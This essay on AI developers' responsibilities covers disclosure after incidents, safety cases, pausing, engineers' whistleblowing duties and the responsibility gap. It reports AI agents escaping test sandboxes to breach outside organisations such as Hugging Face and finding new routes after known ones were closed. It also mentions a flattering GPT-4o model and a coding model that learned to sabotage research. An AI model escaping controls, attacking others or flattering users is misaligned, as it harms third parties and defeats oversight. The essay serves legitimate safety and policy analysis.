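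OpenAI is inconsistent about how much it concedes. In the technical report, it writes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it published the same day, it writes "should have". Only the second amounts to admitting fault, since it implies that a careful company would have acted on what it knew.

The New York Times has since published evidence that supports the stronger wording. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed executives months earlier to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The reporters saw the messages, but the employees are anonymous and the account of what followed comes only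 from them. If their account is accurate, the executives cannot say that nobody could have foreseen this kind of failure.

### How soon the victims heard

OpenAI was slow to discover that its agents had harmed Hugging Face, but once it had evidence of the link, it told the company the same day and the public the day after. It found the link partly by luck. Its investigators had come across Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so that it could cancel them. Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them while dealing with its own breach.

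A case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, looks worse. Reportedly, the access took place on 18 June 2026, OpenAI became aware of it in August, and the Australian government heard on 10 September. The company therefore knew 10 to 40 days before the government did. A company may need some of that time to confirm that its agents were involved. But it can send a private warning before it is certain, and the recipient can then search its own records, which the company cannot see.

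Frenkel and colleagues write that Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed similar incidents, in which their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore learned of the oldest breach about three months after it happened. The most important delay for judging Anthropic is how long it took to tell each organisation after discovering the breach.

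Meta attributed its incident to a contractor's misconfiguration. That explanation can be true but incomplete, because someone at Meta gave the contractor the work and someone could have checked the settings before the test began. Whoever was at fault, the victims need to know what the model reached and whether it can get in again.

### Duties that do not wait for blame

These cases suggest five duties for a team whose system has done harm: to stop the harm, tell those affected, repair the damage, learn why it happened and publish the findings. All five concern what the team does next, so they hold whether or not it was at fault. A driver who hits a cyclist through no fault of her own must still stop and call an ambulance, because she is there and can help. Developers are in a similar position because they can switch the system off and they hold the records of what it did. An inquiry into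 blame may take months, and if the developers waited for it, the victims would suffer from the delay.

The duty to stop is the most urgent, but it depends on what stopping would do. Restoring the old GPT-4o left users with a working service. If people rely on a system that has no earlier version, switching it off may hurt them too, so a team should prepare a fallback before release. OpenAI has since set a stricter rule for its own agents. After the most severe kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The run on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, whereas under the new rule uncertainty would be a reason to pause.

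Lawyers may advise a company to say little, since a warning can sound like a confession. The company can avoid this by describing only what caused the harm. If it writes "Our agents used your credentials on these dates", the victim knows what to do, and the question of negligence stays open. Publishing every detail immediately can also be dangerous, because a description of an unrepaired flaw helps other attackers. When OpenAI discovered on 5 July that its agents had exploited a flaw in another company's software, it told that company privately the next day. The people who can act on a warning should get it first, and the public can have the technical details once the flaw is fixed.

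Repair covers more than the system itself. OpenAI rebuilt its own infrastructure after the breach, but Hugging Face, which had done nothing to cause the attack, also had to investigate and replace credentials. It is fair to expect the company whose agents did the damage to help with that work or pay for it. The GPT-4o case is harder because OpenAI could not reverse decisions that users may already have made on the flattering model's advice, such as quitting a job or breaking off a friendship. Restoring the old model only protected users from then on. OpenAI could at least tell people who had used the flattering model that its advice had been unreliable, so that they could reconsider what they had not yet done.

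Investigators have to look beyond the specific flaw a system used if they want to learn from an incident. In July, OpenAI closed the known routes before restarting the tests, and within about a day the agents had found another. OpenAI made much broader changes after the breach, but in September an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so a fairer test would use a kind of misbehaviour that the monitors' designers have not seen.

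METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In METR's investigation at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues saw the agents' unedited reasoning and corrected the impression that the agents were mainly trying to get answer keys. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. It also excluded its safeguards and its own response from the investigation, so the researchers could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face but not why the staff let the run continue.

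One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected on the forum LessWrong that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that they had a reason to be accommodating, because harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. The best remedy is probably to agree on the terms before any incident, when neither side knows what an investigation will find.

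On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models. Apollo's terms let OpenAI remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

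Companies owe a public account of such failures to other developers and to the people those developers' systems may harm. A company that reads how OpenAI's agents reacted to impossible tasks can look for such tasks in its own tests. OpenAI's accounts of both cases are unusually detailed, and critics rely on them for most of what they know. If critics treated every disclosed failure as proof of wrongdoing, companies would have a reason to publish less. Critics can avoid this by judging a company more harshly for what it hides than for what it reports.

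### A written case before training begins

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Ideally, these documents would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers could use them to justify building a system as well as releasing it.

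A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this run will not harm anyone outside the company", and breaks it down into smaller claims that someone can check. These might be that the agents cannot reach the internet, that a monitor will detect it within minutes if they do, and that someone will then stop the run. The team has to give evidence for each claim, for instance by letting its strongest models try to escape and recording how often they succeed.

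The team also has to show that the layers of protection do not fail together. If each of three layers fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, all three fail once in a million attempts. If two of them always fail together because they share a flaw, all three fail once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times as often.

A safety case would have mattered most on 27 June. The discovery that agents were communicating would have disproved a claim that the argument for the run depended on, so the team would have had to stop and make a new argument. Instead, the run continued because nobody had argued for stopping it.

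OpenAI's guidelines include several checks on the people who write the case. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. After a serious incident, the company is to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings.

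The proposal has limits. OpenAI calls the full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. They would not have applied to the decision to release the GPT-4o update. The people with a veto also work for the company that wants the model, and a team that writes an argument for its own project will tend to find it convincing. The dissenting report helps with this only if its author can upset the training team without being punished for it.

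David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in October 2026 that its main problem is its culture. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and he wants AI companies to adopt the layered precautions of nuclear plants and busy airports. Safety cases can still be useful, but his criticism suggests that a hurried company could fill them in as carelessly as it did its other work. By 18 November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage, and accepted that these requirements slowed its releases. Outsiders will be better able to judge these changes once the new assessors have reported.

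### Whether pausing helps less careful rivals

Developers often object, with some reason, that a company that pauses for safety will fall behind. If a less careful rival then builds the most powerful systems first, the pause may have made the world more dangerous. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that when OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

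The strength of the objection depends on how much a pause reduces the risk from the careful company, how much it lowers that company's chance of leading, and how dangerous its rival would be. Suppose that one of two companies will lead, and that the careful one has a 60 per cent chance. The risk of a catastrophe is 4 per cent if it leads without pausing, 2 per cent if it leads after pausing to improve its safeguards, and 8 per cent if its rival leads. Without a pause, the overall risk is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6 per cent. If pausing lowers the careful company's chance of leading to 55 per cent, the overall risk falls to 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 8 = 4.7 per cent. On these figures, pausing reduces the overall risk as long as it lowers that chance by less than 20 percentage points. But if the risk under the rival were 50 per cent, a loss of 2.5 points would cancel the benefit.

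The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that the objection is strongest when the rival is far more dangerous and the pause is long. A company is badly placed to judge whether its rival is far more dangerous, since every company can tell itself that it is the careful one. It has less reason to believe this if its own agents have just attacked somebody.

In an interview quoted by Zvi, Altman said that safety matters more than any company's momentum. OpenAI has also argued that the pace of progress must increasingly depend on confidence in safety. Neither statement addresses the fear that a rival will not slow down. A better response is to change what rivals do. OpenAI has called for international standards partly to solve such collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, and it plans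 to form a standards body with Google and Anthropic by early 2027. It later proposed that all developers be required to show that their safeguards work before their models exceed agreed levels of ability. An AI-assisted summary of that proposal, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), notes that OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check. Such an agreement would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing for the companies that join it, but a company that stays outside could still use the time to catch up.

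Whatever the answer, the objection is about long pauses in developing new models, so it does not excuse OpenAI's choice on 27 June, which was whether to interrupt one evaluation for a few days. It also covers only the risk from whoever ends up leading, not the harm to other people along the way. Hugging Face was not competing to build the most powerful model, and it never agreed to bear the risks of OpenAI's tests so that OpenAI could stay ahead.

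## When an engineer should object, refuse or report

Suppose the electricity company builds a second AI system to choose which customers with unpaid bills to disconnect. Its objective is to recover as much debt as possible within 30 days. An engineer on the team notices that it tends to pick households that pay within hours of losing power. Some of them pay so quickly because someone at home depends on a ventilator. She tells her manager, who replies that the company keeps a register of customers with medical equipment and never disconnects anyone on it. She has staff phone 200 of the households the system would still disconnect after that check, and four have such equipment but never registered. Her manager thinks the register is at fault, not the objective, and wants to launch next month.

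### What the professional codes require

The 2018 *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) requires computing professionals to report signs of risk. The code adds that if leaders do not act, "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'". Because misguided reports can do harm, engineers must check their evidence first. The code also asks for "extraordinary care" with machine learning and opposes deploying a system with unpredictable risks unless people reassess them frequently.

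Members of the IEEE, the main society of electrical and electronics engineers, promise to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". They also promise not to retaliate against people who report violations, which would bind the disconnection engineer's manager if he were a member. The National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States has a stricter code, under which engineers who are overruled when life or property is in danger "shall notify their employer or client and such other authority as may be appropriate". The manager has overruled the engineer and a life may be at risk, so this code would require her to report the danger beyond him, whereas the ACM's code leaves more to her judgement.

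Neither she nor her manager is likely to lose their job for breaking any of these codes. A medical board can stop a doctor from practising by revoking their licence, and a court can stop a lawyer by disbarring them. The ACM can expel a member, but that person can still work as a programmer. US states license professional engineers, but few software developers need a licence. NCEES, which writes the US licensing exams, dropped its software engineering exam in 2019 after 81 people had taken it in five sittings. The ACM also intended its code as aspirational guidance, not a rulebook. According to Communications of the ACM, this is partly why the revisers replaced the term "moral imperatives" with "ethical principles".

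A licence would help the engineer refuse, because she could tell her manager that approving the system might end her career and that anyone who replaced her would face the same penalty. But a licensing board needs rules precise enough to apply, and the profession has no agreed test for a safe objective. Goetze also considers enforceable professional standards only a workaround for the responsibility gap, because an authority imposes them without settling whether anyone deserves blame. That objection matters more in an inquiry after a death than when an engineer is deciding what to do before launch.

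### Whether reading a code changes decisions

An unenforced code might still remind people of their duties. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had joined a company as lead developer, then responded to 11 short descriptions of ethical dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure. About half had first read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others had read that the ACM Code was the backbone, and had seen a short version of it with a link to the full text.

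The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any vignette, for students or for professionals, but this does not rule out an effect of the code. On the vignette about a responsibility to report, 71 per cent of the professionals who had seen the code (35 of 49) chose the first option, compared with 59 per cent of those who had not (33 of 56). The margin of error on the difference is about 18 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 30 points.

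The comparison group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general reminder. It recorded only what participants said they would do. The result is a reason to expect little from reading a code once. The experiment did not test whether a code works better when a licensing board enforces it or when an engineer can quote it to her manager. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical decisions when participants had a code.

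Knowing about a real scandal may matter more. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions case, in which software in cars reduced pollution only when it detected an official test. Twelve of the students and 42 of the professionals said they would write such software. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards said they would, compared with 12 of the other 44. The students who knew about the scandal may already have cared more about ethics, so the comparison does not prove that this knowledge changed their answers.

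### Two accounts of whistleblowing

McNamara and colleagues note that software engineers at Volkswagen had objected to management but did not take their concerns to the authorities. By one estimate, the excess pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States. Philosophers disagree about when an engineer whose objections have failed must go outside the company.

Richard De George holds that an engineer may report a product outside her company if it threatens serious harm to the public, she has told her superior, and she has tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary. She is obliged to report it outside only if she also has documented evidence that would convince an impartial observer, and good reason to believe that speaking out will bring about the necessary change. The chance of success must also be worth the risk to her.

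Michael Davis objected in 1996 that this account treats whistleblowers like bystanders who could rescue a stranger. We usually expect bystanders to make only small sacrifices, but whistleblowers often lose their careers, and they often fail to prevent the harm. Roger Boisjoly argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. He testified about the decision only after the seven astronauts had died, but many people regard his testimony as a model of whistleblowing.

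Davis instead bases the duty on complicity. In his view, an engineer must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for an organisation she belongs to voluntarily, and if her work will contribute to a serious moral wrong by that organisation unless she speaks. Her belief that this is so must be justified and true.

The disconnection engineer meets De George's first condition, because losing power could kill someone on a ventilator. But so far she has told only her manager, and the company has a safety director who can stop a release. De George would want her to go to the director and then the board before telling anyone outside the company. Davis does not list raising the problem internally first as a separate condition, but if the director fixes the system, her work will no longer contribute to a wrong and she will have nothing to report.

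Suppose the director and the board side with her manager. Her evidence is fairly strong. Four households in 200 is 2 per cent, and allowing for chance, the true share is probably between 0.5 and 5 per cent. If the company disconnects 10,000 households a year, even the lowest figure means about 50 with medical equipment. Suppose also that the energy regulator has a two-year backlog and has never stopped a company from using software. De George would then permit her to report but not require it, because she has little reason to expect success. Davis would require it despite the backlog, because her code picks the households.

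The two accounts also disagree about a colleague in marketing who finds the engineer's test results in a shared folder. If the company ignores his warnings and the regulator is quick to act, De George would require him to report. Davis's theory would not, because his work does not contribute to the disconnections. This seems too lenient when a phone call might save a life, though a defender of Davis could say that the colleague has an ordinary duty to prevent serious harm, apart from any complicity.

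De George's condition about success awkwardly implies that engineers are obliged to do less the more reliably their company and its regulator ignore warnings. The condition works better as advice about whom to tell. If the regulator is too slow, the engineer can try a patients' organisation or a member of the legislature. Davis's account fits her better because she helped build the system, but she cannot be certain beforehand that her belief is true, so in practice she has to act on the best evidence she can get.

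### What protection the law gives

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some employees of companies that train the most powerful AI models. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to fall under the law in January 2026. Covered companies may not punish employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people within the company, but these protections do not cover reports to the press.

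The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. For smaller dangers, California generally protects employees only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken the law. Such a violation can include a large AI developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework.

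SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Under SB 53 (text on FindLaw), an employee need only show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. But this rule would help the executive only if the law protected her reports, and child-safety concerns would not usually count as a catastrophic risk.

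Large developers must also let these employees report dangers anonymously within the company, send them monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter. LawAI criticises the law for leaving out contractors, who often test models for safety. It also points out that the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002 per cent of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for a large developer. The employee can also sue for damages, which may deter the company more.

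SB 53 does not protect the disconnection engineer, because an electricity company does not train frontier models. California's general whistleblower law protects her if she works there and reasonably believes that the disconnections are illegal. New York's law also covers dangers to public health or safety, even when only one person is at risk. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* describes a confidential portal that New York's Attorney General has opened for workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies.

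The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act from August 2026. The directive protects employees, contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Workers can report internally or go straight to the authorities, and they may go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The European AI Office has had an online tool for anonymous reports since November 2025. However, the protection depends on a suspected breach of the law, so it may not cover a danger that no rule addresses yet.

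The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would close that gap for AI workers nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would cover contractors and former employees, and protect warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken the law. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, according to *S. 1792* on the bill tracker Legisletter. Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but think it leaves significant gaps.

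Congress has not passed Grassley's bill. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, but Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still listed it as pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was still working on the defence bill at the start of December. If neither the bill nor the amendment succeeds before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

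### Objecting together

A manager can easily overrule or replace one engineer, so employees sometimes object as a group. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

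Signing a letter with 1,100 others is safer than signing with 12, because companies cannot easily fire so many people. On De George's account, speaking out can also become a duty as support grows, because a warning that would be useless from one person may succeed if hundreds join in. On Davis's account, an engineer whose own system is about to do harm would still have to disclose that particular problem, because a regulator could not learn from a letter about the whole industry which objective is faulty.

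It is hard to know what such letters achieve. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026 and that the leaders of several rival companies agreed. This was two months after "Pacing the Frontier" but also after the breach of Hugging Face, so the timing does not show that the letter persuaded them.

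The effect is easier to see when employees ask for something specific. In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The engineers at the electricity company could similarly refuse to launch the system until staff agree to phone every household before cutting off its power. Their manager could agree to this without abandoning the system.

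Employees who pressure their employer as a group can be wrong together, and they have no special authority to decide how fast a technology should develop. These objections are weaker when employees disclose facts that others can check than when they threaten to leave to get their way.

### Resigning, and who can afford to speak

If the disconnection engineer resigns quietly, the company can still use her code, and her successor may never hear about the four households. Davis's conditions apply to current members of an organisation, so it is unclear whether she would still have a duty to report after leaving. But the reason behind his theory still applies, because her work would still contribute to the harm. The professional engineers' code treats notifying the authorities and withdrawing from the project as separate duties, and engineers must do both if an employer insists on plans that do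 not meet engineering standards.

A researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade", WLRN reports. Giving up a job makes a warning more credible because it shows that the speaker is willing to make a sacrifice for it. But outsiders can do more with a specific warning, such as one that includes the results of the engineer's phone calls.

An engineer can also have good reasons to stay. If the engineer in Widder and Nafus's study had resigned over the videos of garment workers, someone who had not watched them might have finished the project. But almost anyone can justify staying by imagining a worse replacement. The disconnection engineer can test this reasoning by writing down what she expects to change and by when. If nothing has changed by the launch date, she should stop working on the system and report what she knows.

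Speaking out is far riskier for some people than for others. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Most people would admire his choice but not think that everyone must do the same. An engineer on an H-1B visa, a common US work visa for skilled foreigners, usually has no more than 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

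These risks do not excuse everything. Recording a concern in writing usually carries little risk, and even a junior engineer should refuse to falsify a test result. She may lose both her job and her right to stay in the country if she goes to a regulator, so she has a strong excuse not to. She can still give her evidence to a senior colleague who has savings and a secure right to stay. That colleague then has a stronger duty to report, and usually has more influence over the system's objective. A company that makes departing employees choose between their equity and their right to criticise it is partly to blame when they keep quiet.

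## Judging who was responsible for an unintended outcome

If the electricity company launches its disconnection system and someone on a ventilator dies, an inquiry will easily find people to blame, because the engineer had told her manager about the four households. Blame is often harder to assign, because nobody wanted or predicted the harm and the system learned the harmful behaviour in training. Some philosophers see a responsibility gap in such cases.

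### The argument for a responsibility gap

With an ordinary machine, it is fairly clear whom to ask. If a lorry works as its manual describes, the driver answers for where it goes. If the brakes fail without warning, the driver has an excuse and the manufacturer has some explaining to do. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines upset this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

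1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen the outcome.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do.
3. People who cannot predict what a machine will do do not control it and cannot foresee the harm it causes.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. So when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody who is responsible.

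Goetze argues that the machine is not morally responsible because it has no intentions and cannot respond to moral reasons. Matthias concludes in *The responsibility gap* that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept harms that cannot be attributed to anyone under traditional ideas of responsibility.

Cases of misspecified objectives support premise 2, that makers cannot predict what a learning machine will do. OpenAI's designers chose the boat's reward themselves but did not expect the boat to circle in a lagoon. A system that searches for whatever scores best will tend to find strategies its makers did not consider.

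But misspecified objectives weaken premise 3, the step from unpredictability to a lack of control and foresight. Whoever chose the objective steered the system, even without choosing its individual actions. The engineer who rewarded customers' silence, for example, could have foreseen that kind of failure, if not the refund trick itself. Matthias's argument is stronger when the objective was right but the system learned it wrongly. The researchers didn't reward the CoinRun agent for running to the right, although they did put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level.

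### Four gaps instead of one

*Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of four problems. The paper calls that problem the *culpability gap*, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for what an AI system did. In a *moral accountability gap*, the people involved cannot explain to one another, or to those affected, why the system acted as it did. A *public accountability gap* arises when officials rely on a system and cannot give citizens a proper account of its decisions. In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who build and run a system are unaware of their duties to prevent harm, or lack the means or motivation to fulfil them.

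A team can have one of these gaps without the others. Suppose the electricity company's engineer had searched hard for exploits, but the assistant had found one that nobody could have anticipated. There would be a culpability gap, but the company could still tell customers what went wrong if she had kept the reward formula and her reasons for it. If she had instead been plainly careless and the company had kept no records, she would be to blame, but the company might be unable to explain the false promises.

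The distinction matters because engineers can do more about some gaps than others. Although they cannot make somebody blameworthy after the event, they can reduce the other three gaps before anything goes wrong by writing down why they chose an objective and who must watch for its failures.

### Whether the culpability gap is real

Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates a responsibility gap. He argues that our practice of holding people responsible is flexible enough to cover new technology. On this view, customers who receive false promises can demand reasons, ask for repayment and insist on changes, much as they would with any faulty service. A defender of Matthias can reply that these responses may all be sensible even if nobody deserves blame, which is the gap Matthias describes.

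Peter Königs asks why a responsibility gap would be a problem. John Danaher has raised the worry that the public wants the law to punish someone after a serious harm, and may lose trust in the law if nobody deserves punishment. According to *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024), Königs answers that governments can justify sanctions by their effect on future behaviour, and that such sanctions can satisfy the public's desire for justice. This answer is more convincing for companies than for people. A government can defend fining a blameless company to make others test more carefully, but it cannot defend imprisoning a blameless engineer for the same reason.

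Gogoshin accepts that responsibility gaps occur but thinks they are neither new nor special to AI. She doubts that blame does as much good as people assume and cites research on the harm it causes. She would rather examine the people and agendas behind an AI system than preserve the practice of blaming.

In their Cambridge handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), Lauwaert and Oimann argue that autonomous AI need not create a responsibility gap. They think people are responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it through a considered decision and knew or should have known what might follow. As they read Matthias, he also requires control over events once they are under way. Their counterexample is a driver with epilepsy who knows she might have a seizure, decides to drive anyway, loses control and injures a cyclist. She could not steer at the time of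 the accident, but most people would hold her responsible.

The example shows that people can be responsible for harm even if they had no control when it happened. It does not show that control is irrelevant, because the driver controlled whether to set out. Similarly, a team that releases an AI system can no longer choose each of its actions, but it did choose to release the system with that objective.

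Lauwaert and Oimann consider the user the most obvious person to hold responsible. When a self-driving car hits a cyclist, for example, they say the occupant knew that such accidents happen and accepted the risk. This seems too harsh. A careful human driver also knows that she might hit a cyclist, and people do not blame her if one swerves into her path. The occupant deserves blame only if the risk was unreasonable, and she can hardly judge that without seeing the car's test results. If the designers set the penalty for a collision too low, they did so knowing far more about the risk than she did.

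According to the chapter, a gap in responsibility may still remain when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. The coding model that unexpectedly learned to sabotage research is a plausible example, although later teams cannot claim that such an outcome was unforeseeable.

Lauwaert and Oimann also distinguish the responsibility gap from the problem of many hands. In March 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship's design made matters worse. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out how much responsibility each had. Similarly, if investigators cannot decide which of ten engineers was responsible for an outcome, that does not show that all ten are innocent.

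They argue that even if a responsibility gap exists, it may not be a moral disaster. Punishment helps to prevent further harm, but a programmer can sometimes do that by repairing the system. Punishment also affirms that the victim mattered, but a funeral does that too. Both points are true, but a funeral does not tell a family why someone died, and the repair depends on somebody feeling obliged to make it.

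Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that a harm by an autonomous machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as its designers, manufacturers or regulators. They therefore deny that blame can be fitting when nobody can fittingly receive it. They recast the problem as one of control, asking whether the machine keeps risk at a morally acceptable level. If it doesn't, it has a *control gap*, meaning that it controls its behaviour less well than it should. A reward function that favours driving even at one collision per 100 kilometres could produce a car with a control gap. An engineer can find and correct that fault before anyone gets hurt, without first deciding whom to blame.

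These replies show that whoever chose a misspecified objective will often be to blame for it. They don't settle the case of a careful team whose system does harm the team could not reasonably have foreseen. Nobody on the team is to blame, but it would be strange if its members had no more duty to respond than people who had only read about the harm in the news.

### From the parents at dinner to the engineers

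Goetze tries to explain why they cannot. He first rejects four ways of closing the gap because each imposes a new practice instead of drawing on what people already believe about responsibility.

Some writers propose strict legal liability, under which someone has to pay whether or not they were at fault, as the owner of straying cattle may have to. Goetze accepts that this may be good policy. But strict liability is designed to apply without a finding that anyone did wrong, so it gives people no basis for judging the developers. It also has no equivalent of praise, so it doesn't help people decide whether developers deserve credit when a system does good.

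Another approach is to drop control as a requirement for responsibility. Robert Adams holds that people can be to blame for involuntary states such as unjustified anger, and Angela Smith holds that they are responsible for whatever reflects their judgements of value. Adams's view does not settle which of the many people who helped cause a harm should answer for it. Smith's view gives no grounds for holding a developer responsible for system behaviour that she worked to prevent and that horrifies her, because it does not reflect her values.

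A third suggestion is to blame the machine. Thomas Hellström proposed that a system that keeps learning might respond to something like praise and blame. Goetze compares this to retraining a badly raised dog, which may work but does not treat the dog as able to answer for its actions. Building moral rules into the system would not make it responsible either, because it can follow rules without understanding the reasons for them.

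The fourth is enforceable professional rules, which make computing professionals answer for a harm because they are well placed to prevent it. Goetze agrees that they are well placed, but thinks this alone does not explain why people who did nothing wrong should bear the burden.

His own answer starts with an example in which a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it and may have raised the child well, yet people expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a diner at the next table might, people would think they had misunderstood what it means to be a parent.

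Goetze calls the parents' tie to their child's behaviour *moral entanglement*, which exists when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and someone or something else's begins. The parents shaped the child over many years, but the child also acts independently, so nobody can say exactly how much of the outburst came from the parents. This uncertainty gives them a reason to take on some of the duties of a guilty person. Goetze finds the same pattern in dog owners, in citizens whose country commits war crimes, and in Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would think badly of the driver if he felt no worse than a passer-by.

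Goetze holds that a strong entanglement obliges a person to take responsibility, while a weak one gives them only a reason to do so, which other considerations can outweigh. Entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to the person's identity, so a parent usually has a stronger reason to take responsibility for a child's actions than a citizen has for a country's.

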